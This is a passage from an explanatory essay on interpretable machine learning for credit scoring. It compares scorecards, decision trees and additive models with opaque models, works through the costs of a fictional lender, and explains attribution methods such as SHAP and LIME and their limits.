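A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no tests until each one reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. If n past borrowers reached a leaf and d of them defaulted, the predicted risk for everyone there is d/n. A rule list is a simple kind of tree in which the first rule that fits an applicant decides the prediction. The lender's 20,000 loans might produce this one:

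1. One or more missed payments in two years: 1,080 defaults in 3,720 loans, so 29%.
2. Otherwise, card utilisation over 80%: 320 defaults in 2,000 loans, so 16%.
3. Otherwise: 1,000 defaults in 14,280 loans, so 7%.

The applicant again gets 16% and a refusal, but now the only reason is card utilisation. Debt-to-income ratio isn't in the list, so it can't go on the notice. Both sets of reasons are correct because each describes what its own model did. An interpretable model shows how the lender reached its prediction, but another model could have reached the same prediction in a different way.

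Builders want trees that are both accurate and short, so they often minimise

share of training cases classified wrongly + λ × number of leaves

where a larger λ produces a smaller tree. The usual algorithm is greedy, meaning that it picks the best test at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss better trees. Exact methods find the best tree but are slow on large problems. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, look ahead near the top of the tree and search greedily near the leaves. They report a speed-up of orders of magnitude over exact methods with negligible loss in performance.

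Several trees may fit the data about equally well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an algorithm that lists such trees from best to worst. The lender could look through the top few dozen and choose one whose inputs it can defend. The lender should record why it chose that tree, because the choice also determines the reasons that applicants receive.

Decision trees become harder to read as they grow. A tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 leaves. An analyst can still follow one applicant through the ten tests, but can't easily tell how the tree treats applicants in general. The ICO warns that very deep trees and very long rule lists lose much of their explainability, because people can usually reason about only a few variables at a time.

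### Additive models

A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

ln(odds of default) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A scorecard is a special case in which every curve is a step function. With smoother curves, applicants at 81% and 99% utilisation can get different points.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from small decision trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the training. The algorithm fits a small tree to one input, adds a fraction of its predictions to the model, and calculates the remaining errors. It then fits a tree for the next input to those errors, and keeps cycling through the inputs, sometimes for ten thousand iterations. Each step is small, so the order of the inputs hardly matters. The trees for each input add up to a single curve that an analyst can plot.

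The best-known example of such curves exposing a flaw in data comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a separate system that learned readable rules had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. Using the prediction to send these patients home would have put them in danger. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they didn't know what else it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

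In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project for 14,199 patients. It learned the same asthma pattern. Its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve looked odd because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently coded both normal and missing heart rates as zero. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk on this work, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, without anyone noticing.

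Data could mislead a lender in the same way. If the lender had only given small, closely monitored loans to people with a past bankruptcy, few of those borrowers might have defaulted, and a model could learn that bankruptcy lowers risk. A credit analyst would notice this on a curve. But the curve can't show that the pattern is wrong, so whoever reads it has to know enough about lending, or about pneumonia, to find it suspicious.

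Builders who find a bad pattern can delete or redraw the curve. In Caruana and colleagues' model, each curve averages zero over the training data, so removing one does not bias the predictions overall. Retraining the model without the input is less reliable, because correlated inputs may pick up the same pattern. In the pneumonia data, for example, wheezing could partly stand in for asthma. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate additive model and then letting experts prune or extend it, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat.

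Additive models can also include terms for pairs of inputs, written fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), for effects that depend on both. Caruana and colleagues kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 inputs, which raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.857. The wind-farm paper calls models with pairs transparent, while *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) counts the pairs as a loss of transparency. An analyst can read each pair from a heat map, but pairs make a refusal harder to explain. If an applicant loses 12 points for a combination of income and card utilisation, the lender needs a rule for dividing those points between the two before it can rank its reasons. A lender might prefer to leave pairs out if they raise the AUC by only 0.003.

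The number of terms is a harder limit. For a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues had nearly 4,000 inputs, and their model had more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. This explains individual predictions reasonably well, but a flaw like the asthma pattern could go unnoticed among thousands of curves.

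### Making a score move in only one direction

A monotonic constraint forces a score to move only one way as an input rises. For income, it requires that

score(income, other inputs) ≤ score(higher income, same other inputs)

for every possible applicant. Suppose only 40 past borrowers earned more than $15,000 a month, and 10 of them happened to default. Without the constraint, a flexible model might learn that very high earners are risky, and some applicants could then raise their scores by hiding part of their income. The lender would also have to give "income" as a reason for refusing someone because they earned too much.

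In a scorecard, the builder merges or redraws bins until the points only rise or only fall. Tree-building algorithms can reject any split that breaks the required direction. Some methods penalise violations during training, but Tan points out that this leaves some in place and that they are difficult to audit.

The builder still has to choose the right direction for each input. Poretschkin records the expected direction and a reason for it, and makes an exception for people with no loans, who may have little repayment history. On the hand-drawn card, having no property loans subtracts 3 points, having one or two adds 3, and having four or more subtracts 8. A strict constraint to a single direction would have hidden this pattern.

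The guarantee covers only applicants who are identical in every other input. It doesn't make the predictions accurate or fair to different groups, and a model made of a thousand constrained trees is still opaque. The guarantee also may not hold for the raw data. If the lender calculates the change in card balance since last month and constrains the score to fall as that change rises, a higher balance last month improves the score. Tan notes that lenders usually apply constraints to such calculated features rather than to every raw input.

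A model constrained on each input separately can still rank two records in the wrong order. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) constructs an additive model in which more late payments always mean more risk. Yet the model predicts a 50% chance of default for someone with one payment 30 to 59 days late and another over 60 days late, and 40% for someone with two payments over 60 days late. The first person could lower their predicted risk by leaving the less overdue payment unpaid for another month.

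Poretschkin's algorithm-built card has the same flaw. A borrower with one payment 30 to 59 days late and another 60 to 89 days late gets −13 and −24 points, for a total of −37. A borrower with two payments 60 to 89 days late and no shorter delays gets −24 for the late payments and +8 for having no shorter delays, for a total of −16. The second borrower has the worse record but scores 21 points higher, which more than doubles the predicted odds of repayment. This happens even though adding a late payment of either kind never raises the score by itself. Chen and Ye solve this by putting such inputs into a joint term with a constraint on the pair. The lender could also count all late payments together and weight them by severity.

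### Can a colleague actually read it?

A builder can test this before launch by giving a trained colleague the scorecard and 20 past applications and asking them to work out each score and decision by hand. Their answers should match the software's, apart from any agreed rounding. If they don't, either the documentation is incomplete or the software is doing something that isn't on the scorecard.

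The colleague should also be able to define every input in a sentence, including its unit, source and whether a higher value should raise or lower the score. The ICO expects companies to justify heavily engineered features and label them with the attribute they represent. If nobody can explain an input to a colleague, the lender will struggle to explain it to a refused applicant and should probably drop it.

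People can miss a model's errors even when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people who saw models that worked identically but differed in how many inputs they had and whether their workings were visible. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The builder should therefore plant a few errors, such as a reversed sign or an income recorded per year instead of per month, and count how many the reviewers find. If they miss most of them, the builder could show less information, for example only the inputs that moved the score most, and test again.

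## Measuring what an interpretable model costs in accuracy

A lender with an interpretable scorecard needs to know how much accuracy it gives up by not using an opaque model. The loss varies a great deal with the kind of data, so the lender has to measure it on its own applicants. Many people in credit scoring assume the loss is large. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025), for example, describes a trade-off in which large sets of decision trees predict better than logistic regression but are harder to interpret.

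### A chart without data

DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped spread the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It announced its explainable AI programme with a chart in which the more accurate learning methods were harder to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubts that anyone could draw a fair version. For example, it would make little sense to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

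Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument mainly concerns structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or missed payments). She says neural networks and boosted trees often do no better on such data than much simpler models once the inputs are well prepared.

Her best example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was produced. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones.

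Another of Rudin's examples is less convincing. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a score that uses more than 130 inputs. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so matching it doesn't prove that three rules can match a good neural network. She does add that standard machine learning methods are no better than interpretable ones at predicting reoffending.

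The number of inputs also matters because people make typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 4% of forms with four entries. A complicated model may therefore do worse in use than it did on clean test data.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems more practical, because it's hard to prove that no equally good interpretable model exists. A lender would benefit from making this comparison even if nobody required it.

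### Where opaque models do better

Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage on images. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a scorecard that gave points for each pixel would be useless. Text poses a similar problem because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) responds that interpretability takes a different form for raw data, such as visual explanations of an image, and that it doesn't require giving up accuracy there either. This argument is weaker than the one about tables, because a visual explanation may be useful to a radiologist but doesn't let anyone work out the model's output on paper. A lender that wanted to score applicants' written accounts of their finances would have the same problem.

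Opaque models can also do better on tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026), a systematic review, found that neural networks tended to outperform additive models on datasets that were larger or had more inputs. Their advantage has narrowed over time, though, and according to the review it is modest for many tabular uses.

Additive models without pairwise terms have particular trouble when one input's effect depends on another. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tests models on 16 artificial datasets designed to contain such interactions. A model that only adds up separate effects cannot represent the "exclusive or" pattern used in some of these datasets, where either of two conditions alone changes the outcome but both together do not.

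The gap in accuracy can be large on real data too. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 real datasets. In predicting which drivers would accept a coupon, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) reached an AUC of 0.807, while the best neural network reached 0.852. On data about employees' access rights at Amazon, the EBM reached 0.842 and a set of boosted trees reached 0.883. Most of the inputs in both datasets are categories, and the combinations of categories probably matter.

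Interpretable models can also take more work. Rudin acknowledges that building them requires knowledge of the field and sometimes very hard computations, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

### How close the models come on credit data

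Large comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of interpretable additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 model runs, it concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. Interpretable models are therefore not always less accurate, but a lender needs to know how much accuracy they lose on loan data.

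Four of the datasets that Erickson and colleagues used concern credit. HELOC contains data on home-equity credit lines from FICO, the credit-scoring company. The researchers tried up to 200 settings for each model and combined the best ones, with these results:

| Dataset | Records | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Best single model type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.801 |
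| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Credit card defaults | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.796 |

On the three larger datasets, the EBM's AUC came within 0.004 of the best model's, and on HELOC it slightly beat XGBoost. It was 0.009 behind on the German data, but with only 1,000 records, each model's AUC varied by about 0.02 between test splits. Logistic regression fell much further behind, by 0.015 to 0.043. The EBM closed about nine tenths of that gap on the three larger datasets, so much of the accuracy loss attributed to interpretability comes from using straight lines. A scorecard with good bins should fall somewhere within the gap, as Poretschkin's two scorecards did, with AUCs of about 0.85 on what appears to be the Give Me Some Credit data.

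EBMs also seem to lose less accuracy on credit data than on most other data. With error defined as 1 minus AUC, the best model's error on these four datasets was 1% to 4% lower than the EBM's. Across all 51 datasets, some of which used other measures of error, it was 14.4% lower on average.

These results may slightly overstate the EBM's accuracy, because the researchers averaged models trained on eight different splits of the data. To get a model that people could read, a lender would need to merge these or train a single one, and might lose a little accuracy. However, some members of the team develop opaque models included in the comparison, so they had no obvious reason to favour the EBM.

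The best HELOC result came from TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network already trained on many other tables. It takes a lender's past loans and the new application as input, and predicts the outcome without the usual training on those loans. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored 0.854 on average over 49 datasets and XGBoost 0.828, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.010 to 0.047. The latest version, TabPFN-3, had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 credit-default datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*.

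That result is consistent, but logistic regression is among the easiest interpretable models to beat. On HELOC, an earlier version of TabPFN beat the EBM by only 0.002. The newer version may have a bigger lead, so lenders should include it in their own comparisons.

The lender should also try several interpretable models. Billa and colleagues compared seven on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. They also could not reliably predict which model would do best from features of the data such as its size or the balance between outcomes.

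### Why a simple model is often among the best

Researchers call the set of models that perform about equally well on a dataset the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a family of possible models F and a tolerance θ, it is

{f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + θ}

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to this set.

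The tolerance determines which models qualify. Applied loosely to the HELOC results, with AUC in place of loss, a tolerance of 0.005 would include TabPFN, XGBoost and the EBM but exclude logistic regression, while 0.02 would include all four. A lender should therefore base the tolerance on how much money a small difference in accuracy would cost it.

When the Rashomon set is large, many different models predict equally well, and some of them probably have other useful properties, such as being short enough to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, one can prove that the set contains a simpler model before searching for it. This could save a lot of computation, because finding the best simple model is often much harder than training an opaque one.

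In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why simple models are promising for lending. They report that the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a family that perform about as well as the best one, is often large for tabular data in lending, healthcare and criminal justice. They also report that noisier data lead to larger ratios because of how people train models. Loan data are noisy because two borrowers with identical applications can have different outcomes if one of them later loses a job. Memorising such chance events doesn't help a flexible model predict outcomes for new applicants. An analyst who notices this will usually switch to a simpler family of models, which has a larger Rashomon ratio.

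The lender may still not find a simple model that is good enough. It also faces an awkward choice, because models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals. One might approve a loan applicant whom another refuses. Semenova and colleagues argue that this disagreement tends to grow with noise too. When models are equally accurate, the lender can choose one that it can explain or one that treats groups more equally.

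### Setting up a fair comparison

The lender should put equal effort into both kinds of model, because tuning can change which one scores higher. On the German credit data in *TabArena*, the EBM scored 0.790 with default settings and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, scored 0.771. After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM scored 0.796 and the EBM 0.787. A team that tuned only one of the models would have found that one ahead, whichever it chose.

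Equal effort means the same data, the same number of settings to try and similar analyst time. The lender should choose the settings without looking at the held-out test data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* uses nested cross-validation for this, choosing settings on one set of splits and measuring performance on another. If analysts find an error in the data by reading the interpretable model, they should correct it for both models. Otherwise the test would measure the value of the correction as well as the difference between the models.

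The final test should use later applicants, for example by training on loans from 2021 to 2023 and testing on those from 2024. A random split puts loans from the same months in both sets, so it can't show how a model performs when interest rates rise or a new kind of customer arrives. Erickson and colleagues used only datasets suited to random splits, and they report that 68 others met the rest of their criteria but needed a different kind of split. The small gaps in the table above might therefore grow or shrink over time.

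Finally, both models should approve the same number of people. A model that approves the 3,000 applicants it ranks safest can have fewer defaults than one that approves 5,400, even if it is worse at ranking them. The fictional lender should take the 5,400 of 10,000 applicants that each model ranks safest and count the defaults in each group. This count is also more informative than AUC, which includes the order of applicants whom both models would clearly accept or clearly refuse.

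### What half a percentage point is worth

Suppose the lender tests a set of boosted trees against its scorecard. Of the 5,400 people the trees approve, 5.0% (270) default, compared with 5.5% (297) for the scorecard. The lender earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $5,400 on a default, so replacing a defaulter with someone who repays is worth $6,000. The scorecard's 27 extra defaults therefore cost the lender $162,000 a year.

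That figure is very uncertain. If the two default rates came from independent samples of 5,400 loans, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.050 × 0.950 / 5,400 + 0.055 × 0.945 / 5,400) ≈ 0.0043

or 0.43 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from −0.34 to 1.34 points. In money, the scorecard could be anywhere from about $110,000 better to $435,000 worse. One year of loans can't settle the question this way, and the lender would need almost three years of them for a gap of half a point to stand out from chance.

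A paired comparison is sharper because it scores the same people with both models. Most of them get the same decision from both, and only the rest can affect the difference. The results might look like this:

| Decision | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 5,000 | 238 |
| Only the boosted trees approve | 400 | 32 |
| Only the scorecard approves | 400 | 59 |

The totals are still 270 and 297, but the 238 shared defaults cancel out. If a recession had raised them to 300, the gap between the models would still be 27. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 800 people on whom the models disagree:

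√(400 × 0.08 × 0.92 + 400 × 0.1475 × 0.8525) ≈ 8.9 defaults

This standard error is 0.17 percentage points on 5,400 loans, well under half the earlier one. The 95% interval is now about 10 to 44 extra defaults, or roughly $57,000 to $267,000, so the boosted trees are probably more accurate. The paired comparison would reduce the standard error less if the models disagreed about more people.

The lender then has to subtract the extra cost of running the boosted trees. It needs software to estimate the reasons for 4,600 refusals a year, tests that those reasons match the model, and more work from independent validators. If the boosted trees cost $100,000 a year more to run than the scorecard, the best estimate of the benefit falls to $62,000, with an interval from a loss of about $43,000 to a gain of $167,000. For this lender, the scorecard is a reasonable choice even though it is less accurate.

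A lender with ten times as many loans could reasonably decide the other way, because the same gap would be worth $1.62 million a year, while the cost of explaining and validating the model might rise only a little. The lender would still have to give accurate reasons for every refusal.

### When nobody knows who would have repaid

The paired comparison requires repayment data for all 5,800 people in the table. The lender has these data only if it lent to all of them, perhaps because the test data come from a time when its rules were looser. Once the boosted trees are in use, the 400 people whom only the scorecard would approve no longer get loans. The lender can still count the 238 and the 32 defaults, but it can't observe the 59 among those 400 people.

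Two obvious ways to handle the missing outcomes are both biased. The lender could fill them in with the boosted trees' predictions, but it refused these applicants because of those predictions, so the boosted trees would be tested against their own output. It could instead compare the models' AUCs on approved loans only. This tends to put the boosted trees at a disadvantage, because the lender has already used them to reject the applicants they scored as riskiest, and ranking the remaining applicants, who are more alike, is harder.

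Credit bureau records show how some refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. These people may not be typical of refused applicants, since another lender accepted them, and their loans may have had different terms.

The lender can also calculate how many defaults among the 400 people would change its decision. At $6,000 per default, the boosted trees must prevent about 17 defaults to cover their extra cost of $100,000. They are therefore worth using only if at least 49 of the 400 people, or about 12%, would have defaulted.

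To find out, the fictional lender could approve a random 200 of the 400 and wait to see how many default. If 14.75% do, as in the table, it will lose an average of $285 per loan, or $57,000. Its estimate of the default rate will have a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too large to distinguish 14.75% from 12% with much confidence. Since the boosted trees' expected benefit is only $62,000 a year, the lender might sensibly keep its scorecard and skip the experiment. A much larger lender would gain more from the answer and could afford a bigger sample.

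## Explaining the decisions of an opaque model

If the fictional lender replaced its scorecard with boosted trees, it could no longer read the reasons for a refusal from a table of points. It would need software to estimate them. Such software usually produces attributions, which are estimates of how much each input moved an applicant's score away from a baseline, such as the average applicant's score. The best-known methods are SHAP, which divides the gap between the score and the baseline among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's scores for inputs similar to the applicant's.

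### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as members of a team and applies a formula from game theory for dividing the team's winnings. Each member's share, known as a Shapley value, is their average contribution over every order in which the team could assemble.

Suppose the lender's boosted trees also give the refused applicant a 16% risk of default, and that they use only the debt-to-income ratio ("debt ratio") and card utilisation. The average predicted risk across all applicants is 8%. If the lender gives every applicant this person's debt ratio, keeps each applicant's own utilisation and runs the model again, the average rises to 11%. If it replaces only utilisation, the average is 10%. If it replaces both, every applicant has the same inputs as the refused applicant, so the average is 16%.

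When the debt ratio comes first, it adds 3 points (from 8% to 11%) and utilisation adds 5. When utilisation comes first, it adds 2 points and the debt ratio adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives the debt ratio 4.5 points and utilisation 3.5, which sum to the 8-point difference between the average applicant and this one.

For M inputs, the attribution to input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

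The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula meets three conditions. The attributions add up to the gap between the score and the baseline, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution. For a model that adds up separate effects, each attribution is the input's effect for the applicant minus its average effect. The scorecard's shortfalls of 23 points for utilisation and 9 for the debt ratio are therefore SHAP values with the sign reversed.

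The exact calculation is expensive. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, and the model has to score the whole baseline group for each. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, tries only a sample of sets and estimates the attributions with a weighted regression. A set of s inputs gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four inputs, a set of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a set of two has 0.125.

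Boosted trees don't need this sampling because SHAP has an exact algorithm for them that runs in polynomial time, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. But a simple version still compares every applicant with every baseline record. For 4,600 refusals and 1,000 baseline records, that is 4.6 million comparisons for each input in each tree. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) avoids most of this work by counting how often the baseline records follow each pattern of branches, then reusing the counts for every applicant.

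SHAP also depends on how the software fills in the inputs outside S. The calculation above treated the inputs as independent, so it may have included unrealistic applicants, such as someone with huge debts and no card balance. The alternative is to average only over people who have the applicant's debt ratio, but this can give credit to an input that the model never uses if that input correlates with one it does use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such definitions are not interchangeable. Treating the inputs as independent seems safer for a refusal notice, since Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be factors that the model actually scored.

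The scale used for averaging predictions also matters. Software for boosted trees may average log odds instead of probabilities, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows how far apart the results can be. If half the records have log odds of default of 0 and half have 4, their probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. Averaging the log odds first gives 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

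### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take a different approach. LIME creates thousands of variations on the applicant's record, runs the opaque model on each, and gives more weight to the variations closest to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few inputs to the results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

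L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g matches the opaque model f on the weighted variations, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. A variation at distance D from the applicant has weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), so a larger σ widens the neighbourhood.

LIME is fast enough to run on every refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations of the input to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. At that speed, explaining the lender's 4,600 refusals a year would take less than four hours.

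The method assumes that a straight line fits the model reasonably well near the applicant. Suppose that, for someone with this applicant's debt ratio, the lender's trees predict a 16% risk at any utilisation above 80% and a 9% risk below that. If the variations run from 87% to 97% utilisation, the score never changes and LIME gives utilisation no weight. If they run from 60% to 100%, utilisation gets a large weight. The width of the neighbourhood can determine whether utilisation appears on the notice. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest measuring how well g fits the variations and showing the user the result.

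For neural networks, a common alternative is integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline record x′ to the applicant's record x and adds up how sensitive the score is to each input along the way:

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The software approximates the integral with a few dozen steps. The method requires a smooth model, so it doesn't suit decision trees, whose scores stay flat and then jump.

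### The baseline is a policy choice

The lender compared its applicant with all applicants, but it could equally have compared the applicant with only those it had approved. That would have changed the main reason for the refusal, even with the same model and applicant.

| | Against all applicants | Against approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the baseline group | 8% | 5% |
| With the applicant's debt ratio only | 11% | 6% |
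| With the applicant's utilisation only | 10% | 9% |
| With both | 16% | 16% |
| Attribution to debt ratio | 4.5 points | 4 points |
| Attribution to utilisation | 3.5 points | 7 points |

Compared with approved applicants, the debt ratio adds 1 point if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, for an average of 4. Utilisation adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 7, so it becomes the main reason. Both calculations are correct, but they explain different gaps, one of 8 points and one of 11.

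Sudjianto and Burakov found the same reversal in simulated credit bureau data. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of their available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the score gap between this applicant and a broad sample of people who narrowly passed. When the comparison included only passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, revolving credit use contributed most, because those applicants used only 27% of their limits on average.

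*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full data as the reference makes a negligible difference as long as their distributions match, though heavily skewed reference data can distort SHAP values substantially. Approved applicants differ from all applicants by design, so the lender can't assume that the choice between those two groups makes little difference. Using a single reference record instead of a group doesn't avoid the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that using zeros, means or medians can change the attributions fundamentally.

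A baseline can also go out of date. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) proposes a sliding one, such as the last six months of applicants, so that explanations reflect the current population. But two identical applicants could then get different reasons in March and September even if the model hasn't changed, and the lender would have to keep every version of the baseline to show why the reasons differed.

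Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) warn in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* that an institution can choose its explanation method after the fact to make its decisions look less biased. They propose publishing causal assumptions before deployment and tying each decision's evidence to them. A lender could apply the same principle more simply by recording, before launch, who is in the baseline group and from which dates, how the software fills in the other inputs, which scale it uses, and the reasons for these choices.

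People who narrowly passed seem the best baseline for refusal notices, as with the scorecard. The CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B doesn't describe a comparison with everyone approved, so a lender using the table's right-hand column would have to show that its results were substantially similar to those of an accepted method.

### When inputs overlap

In SHAP, correlated inputs can split the credit for one factor, as they did on the scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two identical indicators of the same delinquency. Whichever is added first gets all the credit and the other gets none, so averaging over the possible orders gives each half.

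Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as one block, because changing one without the others would produce a record that no applicant could have. The lender should define its blocks before it sees any explanations, because the grouping can change the order of the reasons.

Grouping doesn't help when two inputs are merely similar and the lender wants to know which matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on the inputs to different degrees. If one model relies more on card balance and another on utilisation, a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other. For boosted trees, the paper derives an attribution ratio of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between two inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, one input could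 receive about five times as much attribution as another that is just as useful.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines this kind of instability by comparing the overall SHAP rankings of inputs in 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, but one input about past repayment took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The rankings as a whole were far more consistent than chance. A lender could probably rely on the top of such a list, but should be careful about a fourth reason that scores only slightly above the fifth. These rankings were across all customers, though, and the reasons for a single refusal could vary more.

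### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a point in the applicant's favour.

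Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data on reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, perhaps because it has 20 inputs and COMPAS has seven. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the amount of disagreement depends on the kind of data.

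They also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Some of these disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients measure how the score responds to a tiny change in an input, while integrated gradients measure how far the input moved the score from a baseline. An input can have a large effect by one measure and none by the other. In the LIME example above, utilisation made a 7-point difference, but small changes to it made none. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because plain gradients agreed closely with their smoothed version but disagreed strongly with integrated gradients. Conflicts between methods meant to measure the same thing are more worrying.

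*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. The resulting explanations would be easier to use. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a lender would still need to test the explanations against the model.

### What the theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near an applicant. For example, suppose models A and B use only card utilisation, and both have an average score of 9% over the baseline group. Both give 16% to an applicant at 92% utilisation, so their attributions are identical, with 7 points assigned to utilisation. Model A predicts 16% for everyone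 above 80% utilisation, while model B predicts 16% only above 90% and 9% just below that. If the applicant pays off enough to reach 88%, they pass under model B, but model A still gives them 16%.

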